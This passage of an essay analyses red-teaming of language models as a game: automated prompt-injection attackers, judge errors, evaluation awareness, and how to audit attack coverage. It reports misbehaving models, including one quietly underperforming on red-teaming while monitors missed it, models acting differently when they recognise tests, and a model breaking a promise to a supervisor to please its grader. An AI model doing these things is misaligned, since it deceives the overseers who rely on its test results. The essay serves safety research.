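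Computer code allows a more direct test. In *Peer Pressure*, the attacker edits a real program to complete a development task while hiding a security weakness. It receives a reward only if the edited program builds, passes its tests and completes the task, and a real exploit works on it in an isolated environment. The reward is larger if the defenders miss the weakness or, in one version, report the wrong location. Running the exploit also shows which part of the program the weakness affects, so the defenders can learn to locate it.

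The attacker also writes harmless edits, so a defender can't do well by flagging everything. Pahwa and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable edits the defender flags and the share of harmless edits it passes. Guessing scores 50%. Their 7-billion-parameter defender reached 64.8% on four programs in three programming languages, all absent from its training. It beat a model trained on fixed examples by 5.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.4, but its error rate, averaged over vulnerable and harmless edits, was still 35.2%.

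Running an exploit gives much stronger evidence of success than a judge's opinion, because a working exploit proves that the weakness exists. A failed exploit is harder to interpret, since the program may still contain a different weakness that no test covers. Pahwa and colleagues also give the attacker a location where they already know an exploit works, so the attacker learns to hide known kinds of weakness and doesn't search for new ones.

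ACEA applies a similar idea to conversations by giving the target fake secrets, such as invented account numbers. If one of these secrets appears in a reply, the target has leaked it rather than made it up. Many other harms have no such test, and Pahwa and colleagues had to use models as judges again when they applied their method to jailbreaks. Attack success fell from 36.0% to 4.6% according to a judge that was not used in training, which makes it less likely that the defender had merely learned to satisfy the training judge.

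### OpenAI's automated attacker

In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI describes its own loop of this kind. It trained the attacker with about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training. It trained a varied set of defenders at the same time. Each scenario specified what the attacker could control, such as the text of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. The defenders were rewarded both for resisting the attack and for completing the user's task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

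Training against many defenders resembles PSRO's use of a pool. But *GPT-Red* gives no full payoff table or rule for choosing among defenders, so it is unclear how closely that choice resembles an equilibrium mixture.

After training, GPT-Red found a successful indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that were not part of its training, compared with 13% for human testers. One successful attempt was enough for a scenario to count, so these figures also depend on how many attempts each side made. In a more realistic test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cancelling another customer's order.

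OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The resulting flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The test scenarios were also new. This is good evidence that training worked against this attacker. *GPT-Red* also reports that the model's normal abilities did not suffer.

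The 0.05% figure measures a defender's response to an attacker that can no longer adapt. For example, in round 2 of the four-asset run, the attacker always strikes A. A defender who guards A loses nothing to that attacker but would lose 4 to one who switched to B. The defenders that Ma and colleagues trained against a single fixed attacker had the same problem.

Earlier versions of OpenAI's GPT-Red had helped train every production model since GPT-5.3, yet the final version could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The attacker's latest improvement was therefore enough to overcome defences trained against its predecessors. The next improvement might be smaller, since the final version also used more computation than earlier ones, but only another round of training would show this.

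GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect resistance to GPT-Red's direct injections, a failure rate of 0.05%, did not extend to every other attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes an older test with known prompt injections in search results and tool outputs, on which the model scored 0.910, a failure rate of about 9%. In tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, it did about as well as GPT-5.5. The tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the rates are not directly comparable.

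OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defender, and in these tests the attacker controls only one message in its final attack. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In practice, successes may cluster in a few scenarios, where an attacker would do much better, while every attempt fails in most of the others. The 84% figure is a share of scenarios, not queries, and comes from indirect injections against an older model, so the difference between 84% and 0.05% does not measure the effect of training GPT-5.6.

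### After GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reuses the GPT-Red evaluations for the company's next major model and reports that resistance to indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra's resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. The 96.23% figure appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol's. If so, Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, about 75 times its published failure rate on direct ones.

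These evaluations date from GPT-5.6, so they show that Astra resists an established attacker. They don't measure how often an attacker retrained against GPT-5.6 or Astra would succeed, which PSRO would need next. OpenAI also mentions new rounds of testing with its "latest internal red-teaming attackers", but in the card's overview it doesn't report their success rate or whether they had been trained against Astra.

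The jailbreak tests for Astra provide some evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attackers. Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training. Another test used attackers that change their approach during a conversation and differ considerably from those used in training. In that test, the model succeeds against a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*, which reflects the risk from a persistent attacker better than an average over attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test.

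These tests are valuable, but training on thousands of conversations with the finished model, rather than adapting during one, would give an attacker time to find weaknesses that its existing strategies miss. To measure the difference, OpenAI could continue GPT-Red's training against a fixed version of Astra, then compare the old and new attackers on the same scenarios with the same judge and number of attempts. An outside auditor with enough access could also run this comparison.

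OpenAI has also retired two older prompt-injection tests, including the one on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, because recent models score near the maximum. Retiring them makes sense for measuring progress, but PSRO would keep the old attacks in its pool because a later defence might be vulnerable to them again. OpenAI partly covers this risk by rechecking new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing.

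Using the newest model as the attacker carries its own risk, because the model may hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra quietly underperformed on tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

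## Payoffs a developer can observe only in part

When a red-teaming model holds back, its attacks are weaker than they could be, so the payoff table understates the risk. A judge can also misread a reply, and a success rate leaves out how often people will try an attack and how much harm each success does. Outside attackers may have aims that the red team never considered, and the model being tested may behave differently when it recognises a test. More testing of the same kind helps with only some of these problems.

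### Judges that make mistakes

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human annotators on 596 model outputs from HarmBench. One judge was a classifier trained for the job, and the other three were small general-purpose language models that Gao prompted to grade the outputs. The annotators labeled about 270 of the outputs (45%) harmful. The table shows the success rate that each judge's labels would have produced, calculated from Gao's figures. A false alarm is a harmless output that the judge flags, and a miss is a harmful output that it passes.

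| Judge | Reported success rate | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 16% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 1% | 94% |

Larger judges may well do better, and Gao did not tune the grading instructions. But the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak with a measured success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

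If a developer knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the reported rate. Let *p* be the true success rate, *f* the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags and *m* the share of harmful outputs that it misses. The judge then reports a rate of

*q* = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

If a judge wrongly flags 3% of failed attempts and misses 20% of successful ones, an observed success rate of 12% implies a true rate of about 11.7%. The two rates are close because the errors nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 117 succeed. The judge misses about 23 of those and wrongly flags about 26 of the rest.

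An observed rate of 2% gives a corrected rate of −1.3%, which is impossible. With this judge, a model that never failed would still show a rate of about 3%, so the developer can't distinguish an observed 2% from a true rate of zero. Small errors in estimating the judge's accuracy also change the result. If the false alarm rate were really 1%, the same observation would mean a true rate of 1.3%.

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. In the 12% example, precision is 78% and the corrected rate is 9.4%. This is too low because the method removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful outputs the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common successes are. The same judge's precision would fall to 21% if only 1% of attempts succeeded, so precision measured on a test set where nearly half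 the outputs are harmful doesn't apply to a well-defended model.

People have to label a sample of outputs to detect any of this, because running more attacks only produces more scores from the same judge. Estimating a 3% false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 harmless outputs, which should come from the attack and model in question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the results of five attacks against four models. On a balanced selection of these, judges often did little better than chance. On responses to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

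Those figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. A first judge had already classified every labelled output as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the same reason, the data can't show how much harm the first judge missed. But the data describe the outputs that decide whether an attack counts as a success. A vote among several judges wouldn't solve the problem, since Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

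Optimisation makes judge errors worse. An attacker's oracle keeps whatever scores highest, including harmless outputs that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. A defender in training can learn to produce harmful outputs that the judge scores as harmless. When Gao put a refusal sentence in front of harmful text and changed nothing else, the language-model judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. Schwinn and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The HarmBench classifier resisted such additions, but Gao still reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts by using the classifier's weights to search for a misleading ending.

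Misses are more dangerous for a developer than false alarms, because someone may catch the false alarms when checking flagged outputs before retraining the model. Hardly anyone rereads the thousands of outputs that the judge passed, so the labelled sample has to include some of them.

### From one attempt to a campaign

An average success rate understates the risk from an attacker who can retry. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines an alternative that counts a harmful request as successful if any of *N* attempts works. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%.

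Retrying helps less if successes are concentrated in a few requests. If 2% of harmful requests always work and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 2%, but trying a randomly chosen request 100 times has only a 2% chance of ever succeeding. A developer can distinguish this case from one where every request has a 2% chance on each try by testing each request many times and keeping the results separate.

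False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. With a 3% false alarm rate, a model that never fails has a 95% chance of at least one flagged output in 100 attempts. Schwinn and colleagues saw this with the Best-of-N attack, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it had the lowest success rate after they corrected for the judge's precision. They advise collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. Having a person read the flagged outputs would be better still, and at this rate there would be only about three to read per hundred attempts.

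If 3,000 independent attempts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is 5%. If the judge misses 20% of failures, the limit rises to about 0.125%. Ten times as many attempts, still with no failures seen, would lower the limit to a tenth.

The limit applies only to the attacker that made the 3,000 attempts, and more attempts by that attacker would not extend it to others. A newly trained attacker using a different kind of prompt could still succeed half the time.

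### How much each success matters

In the four-asset game, a tester who records only whether a strike succeeded treats every asset as worth 1. In the resulting equilibrium, the defender guards each asset a quarter of the time. Even if every success rate in the tester's table is exactly right, an attacker who strikes A would then earn 4.5 on average, compared with 2.4 against the correct defence.

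The same thing can happen with attacks on a language model. Suppose one attack gets the model to write an insult 10% of the time, and another gets useful help with a cyberattack 0.5% of the time. By success rate, the insult is the best response. If the developer considers the cyberattack 100 times as harmful, its expected harm is 0.5, against 0.1 for the insult, and the next defence should concentrate on the cyberattack. The cyberattack becomes the best response once it is considered more than 20 times as harmful, so the developer needs only a rough idea of the relative harm. However, 300 attempts at the cyberattack would have a 22% chance of producing no successes, and its estimated harm would then be zero however harmful the developer considered it.

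More testing gives a better estimate of the 0.5%, but the weight is a judgement about consequences outside the test. A developer can re-solve the game with several plausible weights, as with the costs in a network simulator. The developer also has to distinguish the harm to others from the benefit to the attacker. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's payoff as the importance of the aim to the attacker multiplied by how well the reply serves it, or zero if the defence blocks the request. For most of the analysis, the paper counts every reply that gets through as a full success, which it describes as a conservative choice. This avoids grading the replies, but it treats a vague answer as if it were as useful as a working plan.

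### What outside attackers want

Red-teaming can show which attacks work, but not how many people want to use them or what they would give up to do so. Game theorists have two main ways to handle unknown payoffs. The first is to use a prior, which assigns a probability to each type of attacker the defender might face. This makes the game Bayesian, and its equilibrium includes a strategy for every type. The second is to prepare for the worst type in a chosen set.

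Suppose the defender of the four assets may face either a thief, with the original attacker's payoffs, or a rival who wants only C. The defender's losses are the same as before. If the rival is less than about 55% likely, the best defence is still to guard A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the rival is 60% likely, the best defence guards C two thirds of the time, A one third of the time and B never. The defender then loses 2.0 on average, compared with 2.16 under the old defence. But if the prior is wrong and every attacker is a thief, the defender loses 4 under the new defence, compared with 2.4 under the old one.

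A defender who prepares for the worst type would keep the old defence, which loses at most 2.4 to the thief and 2 to the rival. Keeping it loses 0.16 more on average than switching if the 60% estimate is right, but 1.6 less if every attacker is a thief.

The worst case depends on which types the analyst includes. If the set covers every possible aim, the worst attacker is one who wants whatever hurts the defender most, and the game becomes zero-sum in the defender's losses. A developer can solve that game without knowing anything about real attackers. The resulting defence may be needlessly cautious, for example by refusing many ordinary requests to prevent an attack that nobody wants to make.

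The best defence also depends on how hard each attack is to prepare. If preparing a strike on A reduced the original attacker's payoff by 3, the equilibrium defence would guard A only 23% of the time, B 59% and C 18%. If preparation turned out not to reduce the payoff at all, the attacker could earn about 4.6 by always striking A. A developer who assumes that a difficult attack will deter people therefore takes a large risk, especially if someone later publishes a tool that makes it easy.

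Logs of real misuse contain some evidence about attackers' aims, but mainly from attempts the developer detected. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* treats learning attacker models from jailbreak logs and red-team records as an unsolved problem. It also lists the choice of priors over possible failures as a central difficulty, because rare severe failures matter more than average ones.

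Wu and colleagues show how much uncertainty about aims can cost a defender. In their model, an attacker hides an aim behind a disguise, such as role-play or a little-used language. The defender has a limited budget for blocking combinations of aim and disguise. If the budget could fully block *c* combinations and there are *S* disguises, the attacker's equilibrium success rate is

1 − (*c* / *S*) *p*<sub>max</sub>,

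where *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely aim. With ten disguises and a budget of two, an attacker whose aim is known succeeds 80% of the time. With five equally likely aims, the rate is 96%, and no other prior over those five aims is worse for the defender. The formula assumes that learning to resist one disguise gives no protection against another. Wu and colleagues also analyse games where some protection carries over.

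The proposed remedy is to mislead the attacker. The defender appears to accept some harmful requests but gives harmless, uninformative answers, so that a disguise it can easily block looks like a weak spot. An attacker who believes this uses that disguise every time, and the defender no longer needs to cover the other nine. With a budget of two, the defender can now block two of the five aims completely, which lowers the attacker's success rate from 96% to 60%.

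Misleading answers work as a defence only while the attacker believes them. Someone who asks for malicious code can run it and discover that it does nothing. Such answers could also distort the developer's own tests. A judge that reacts to harmful-sounding text would count them as successes, and the red team's oracle would keep choosing the decoy over real weaknesses. Some models already give deceptive replies that sound harmful and fool safety classifiers, according to 2025 work by Panfilov and colleagues that Schwinn and colleagues cite. A red team that wants accurate payoffs therefore has to check whether an answer would help the attacker.

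### When the model recognises the test

A model that waits until the tests are over, as in the testing game, has to tell tests from real use, and current models often can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) assembled 746 transcripts from tests and real conversations and asked 12 models where each came from. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors. These results measure what models can recognise when asked, and models may not consider the question otherwise.

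Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is a poor way to measure whether it recognises them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who counted only the remarks would have thought the newer model was less aware of tests.

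Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity reveals that it has recognised a test without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they used to read the model's internal activity could reliably predict when the sign would appear. With a system prompt that reminded it of its identity, the model marked 99.7% of its answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but only 5% of its answers to HarmBench requests. For this model at least, exam questions were much easier to recognise as tests than harmful requests.

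Recognition affects the payoff table only if it changes what the model does. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 adversarial prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its safety. Some prompts may make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, so the difference doesn't prove that recognition caused the refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the prompts that provoked the most remarks about tests.

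*Value Leakage* (2026) has more direct evidence, from an experiment on how much models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the task was an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

A model may also behave well because it expects a reward for it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of an OpenAI o3 checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had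 to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in trivial choices of coding style, where neither option was more honest. The checkpoints had no safety training, so these rates don't describe the released o3. But they show that results on the same test can depend heavily on a belief that the payoff table doesn't record. If the tests make it obvious that the grader rewards honesty, the table contains a rate like the 9%, and the developer learns little about how the model behaves when it believes something else.

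An equilibrium computed from payoffs measured in tests may not be an equilibrium of the game played in real use. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations, it fails 1.9% of the time in testing and 9.1% in use. A second model that fails 4% of the time everywhere would fail about twice as often as the first in testing, but less than half as often in use. A developer who solves for an equilibrium using the test results would therefore give too much weight to the first model. More tests of the same kind would not correct this, because they would only estimate the 1.9% more precisely.

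Training on test results can widen this gap in behaviour by rewarding models for recognising tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

The gap probably depends on the type of attack. A real attacker's jailbreak may look as much like a test as the red team's version, in which case the model should be equally cautious with both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in deployment. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation. Real jailbreak attempts would be a better comparison for that evaluation, since ordinary users rarely write anything like them.

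Indirect prompt injection is different because the planted instruction arrives in the middle of ordinary work. An invented company with a nearly empty inbox may be easy to recognise as a test, while a real attack looks like any other email. A developer could estimate how much this affects the failure rate by planting the same instruction in invented tasks and in copies of real ones, with the users' permission, and comparing the results.

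## Auditing a red-teaming programme with new best responses

A red team's success rate covers only the attacks it tried, so it doesn't show how often a better attack would succeed. An outside auditor could search for a better attack the way double oracle and PSRO do, by looking for a new best response. The procedure below is built from published methods and is not an established auditing standard, although some recent agreements between developers and evaluators contain parts of it.

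### The procedure

1. Freeze the deployed system, including the model, its filters, its instructions and the tools it can use.
2. Rebuild the payoff table by rerunning the developer's attacks against its defences, with the same judge and test conditions throughout.
3. Train a new attacker against the frozen system. State the budget in advance, in queries, computing time and hours of human work.
4. Test the finished attacker on new scenarios, using a judge that played no part in its training.
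5. Report the gain, which is the new attacker's success rate minus that of the developer's strongest attack on the same scenarios.
6. After the developer patches the system, freeze it again and repeat.

The auditor has to freeze the software around the model as well as the model itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, that an evaluator who tests only an agent's model may miss the effect of the software around it. Better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If a developer assigns its users at random to several systems, the auditor has to freeze all of them and attack the mixture.

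Step 2 can be done with only part of the table. A developer with 8 defences and 12 attacks has a table of 96 entries, but the attacker's gain depends only on the system now in use, so the 12 entries for that system are enough to identify the developer's strongest attack. If the auditor can't test all 12, the optimistic certificate for incomplete tables gives an upper bound on how much the untested ones could add. The other 84 entries show whether a patch has reopened an old weakness.

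Step 4 uses new scenarios because an auditor who tries many attackers and keeps the best will overstate that attacker's success rate. Suppose 50 attackers each have a true success rate of 2% and make 500 attempts each. The highest measured rate will typically be about 3.5%, a false gain of 1.5 percentage points. A second test of that attacker alone would typically give a rate close to 2%. Step 4 also uses a new judge because the attacker may have learned to fool the one used in training. The auditor should still correct for the new judge's errors.

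### A worked example

Suppose the developer claims that its red-teaming has good coverage, meaning that no attacker with a stated budget would do much better than the developer's strongest attack. That attack succeeds in 10 of 500 attempts on the frozen system, or 2% (95% confidence interval about 1.1% to 3.6%). The auditor trains a new attacker within the budget, and it succeeds in 60 of 500 attempts, or 12% (about 9.4% to 15.1%). The gain is 10 percentage points (about 7 to 13).

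This refutes the developer's claim of coverage, since one example is enough to show that such an attacker exists, however the auditor found it. The measured gain is again only a lower bound. A better search might find an attack that succeeds 30% of the time, but the 12% attack would still refute the claim.

The interval assumes that the attempts are independent. If the auditor made ten attempts in each of 50 scenarios, and the attack always worked in six scenarios and never in the others, the 500 attempts would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. The interval would then widen to about 5.6% to 23.8%. That is still well above 2%, but the corrected interval for a smaller gain might include 2%. Smaller gains also take more attempts to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack that succeeds 4% of the time from one that succeeds 2% of the time, the auditor would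 need about 1,140 independent attempts with each.

Comparing success rates also assumes that the two attacks do similar harm when they succeed. If they don't, the auditor has to weight each rate by the harm that attack does before calculating the gain.

Suppose the developer then trains the model on the auditor's successful attacks, and the attacker's success rate falls to 1%. The auditor has to train an attacker again, on the patched system, to find out whether a different attack would now succeed. If three audits with the same budget find gains of 10, 5 and 1 points, that is some evidence of progress, but if the third had only a tenth of the others' budget, its smaller gain might only reflect a weaker search.

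### What a failed search is worth

Suppose the auditor's attacker also succeeds in 10 of 500 attempts. The measured gain is zero, with a 95% interval of about 2 percentage points either way. This interval covers the sampling error in comparing two known attackers, but not the chance that the search missed a better one.

A failed search is more reassuring when the search was likely to find an attack if one existed. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a 12% attack exists within the budget. If the search would find such an attack 80% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to about 17%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

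An auditor can estimate this detection rate by running the same search on older versions of the system, which have weaknesses that the developer has since fixed. The people running the search shouldn't know what those weaknesses are. If they find 8 out of 10, the detection rate for weaknesses of that kind is probably between 49% and 94%. The true rate for the current system may well be lower, because the developer's red team found all ten old weaknesses and any that remain may be harder to find. Even so, a search that found only one of the ten would offer little reassurance.

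### New attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that new attackers can overturn good test results. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

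The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose search methods with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Their automated attackers propose prompts, score the results and use the most promising prompts to write better ones. One version uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Another uses a genetic algorithm, in which a language model generates changes to earlier attacks. The table gives results for some of the defences.

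| Defence | How it is meant to work | Successful search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Genetic | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Genetic | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
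| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Genetic | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Genetic | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request | Genetic | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for AI agents, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% against MetaSecAlign. A developer with only those results would have had an accurate payoff table for the attacks tested but would have greatly underestimated the risk.

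The judge is unlikely to explain the difference, because Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. They also warn that test conditions differed between defences, so the 71% for PIGuard doesn't prove it is the best of them. They set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An auditor who copied this approach could refute a claim that a system is secure, but would need a fixed computing budget to refute a claim that it is secure against attackers with limited means.

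Most of these defences had not been through many rounds of attack and repair. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, adversarial training made models meaningfully robust only when the training loop kept searching for new attacks, and then only against the kind of attack it searched for. A developer that red-teams every release might therefore hope to do better than the 12 defences.

Research on the game Go gives some reason for caution. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker was not good at Go in general. Its best-known trick is to lead the program into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three remedies: training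 on positions built to show the weakness, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring trick, so the programs had learned to resist only particular versions of it.

Go is also unusually easy to audit, because the rules determine who won and there is no judge to fool. Similarly, the finished GPT-Red has since broken nearly every language model that its predecessors helped train.

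### Attacks the search can't reach

An auditor should use human attackers as well as automated ones, because an automated attacker finds only what its training and tools allow. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with over 500 entrants, but an auditor who had relied on the program alone would still have missed attacks that people could find.

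The audit misses some failures because the auditor has frozen the wrong thing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version of a model couldn't have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do damage inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning.

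An auditor can partly answer this by freezing a model that the company already uses internally, together with its monitors, and training an attacker against both. An attack then counts as successful only if it causes the harm and the monitors miss it. But it is hard to freeze how staff respond. They may react differently during an audit, and they can't investigate every attempt in a search that makes thousands.

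### Cost and the choice of where to look

Searching for an attack usually takes far more computation than testing it. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known method that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of 20 tokens. The 500 attempts in the worked example are negligible by comparison.

An auditor can refute a claim of coverage on a small budget, although a failed search on that budget supports only a limited conclusion. If an attacker reaches 12% after 5,000 queries, the auditor doesn't need to run the other 251,000 to refute the claim. The auditor can also report the gain at several points during the search. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, an attacker with a larger budget would probably do better.

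Auditors also have to decide which parts of a system to examine. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* proposes treating this as a Stackelberg security game. An auditing organisation divides a limited supply of reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents, between domains such as coding, medicine and law. The adversary may be a real attacker who looks for lightly monitored areas, or a way to represent uncertainty about where failures will occur. The reviewers then use red-teaming and jailbreaking within their assigned domains.

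The proposal therefore addresses where to search, while double oracle and PSRO address how to search. These two decisions affect each other, as the four-asset game shows. Suppose A, B, C and D are domains in which an undiscovered failure would do 6, 4, 2 and 1 units of harm, and the auditor can examine only one. If an audit always finds the failure in time for the developer to fix it, the solution is the same as before. The auditor examines A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, which keeps the average harm to at most 2.4.

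If an audit finds the failure only half the time, and the auditor examines A with probability *p*, an attack on A does 6(1 − 0.5*p*) units of harm on average and an attack on B does 4(1 − 0.5(1 − *p*)). Both equal 3.6 at *p* = 0.8. An auditor with a weaker search should therefore concentrate more on the most dangerous domain, and needs to know the search's detection rate before dividing up the work. One way to estimate that rate is to test the search on old weaknesses, as described above.

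*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* reports that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have for years used this kind of model to schedule patrols or allocate staff, and that the models have saved the US government over $100 million. Applying it to AI is still only a proposal. An airport's targets, such as its terminals, are known, but an AI agent's task may combine coding, web search and medical advice, so it is unclear what counts as a separate target. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests also make different kinds of mistakes, and according to the paper, no single framework yet covers them all.

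### Developers who train to the auditor's attacker

A developer that knows how the auditor searches can train its model to resist that search in particular. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same problem with the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

The procedure already limits this problem by training a new attacker after each patch. The auditor can limit it further by changing the learning algorithm between audits and keeping the details secret until the developer has frozen the system.

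The auditor can also hold back some results. In the worked example, the auditor could group the new attacker's 60 successes by strategy, give the developer half of the groups and keep the rest until after the patch. If the disclosed attacks then succeed 1% of the time and the withheld ones still succeed 10%, the developer has fixed particular attacks and left related ones open. Withholding attacks leaves users exposed to them for longer, so an auditor should do this only for a short time and never with the most dangerous ones.

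The choice of domain also needs to be kept secret from the developer. A developer that knew the auditor would examine only medical advice could put all its effort there. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* proposes randomising checks so that they are not predictable. An auditor could publish the probability of auditing each domain and draw the domain only after the freeze. The developer would then have to prepare each domain in proportion to its risk of being audited, which is highest where failures would do the most harm.

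### Too much access or too little

Auditors rarely have the same access as the attackers they imitate. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking, which outside attackers may not see, so a developer could fairly object to the result. An auditor can respond most simply by repeating the finished attack through the public interface. Suppose the attack succeeded 12% of the time with the extra access. If it still does, the access only made the attack easier to find. If the rate falls to 3%, part of the system's safety depends on keeping information secret, and the auditor should report both figures. With MELON, learning how the defence worked raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%, so secrecy helped only a little.

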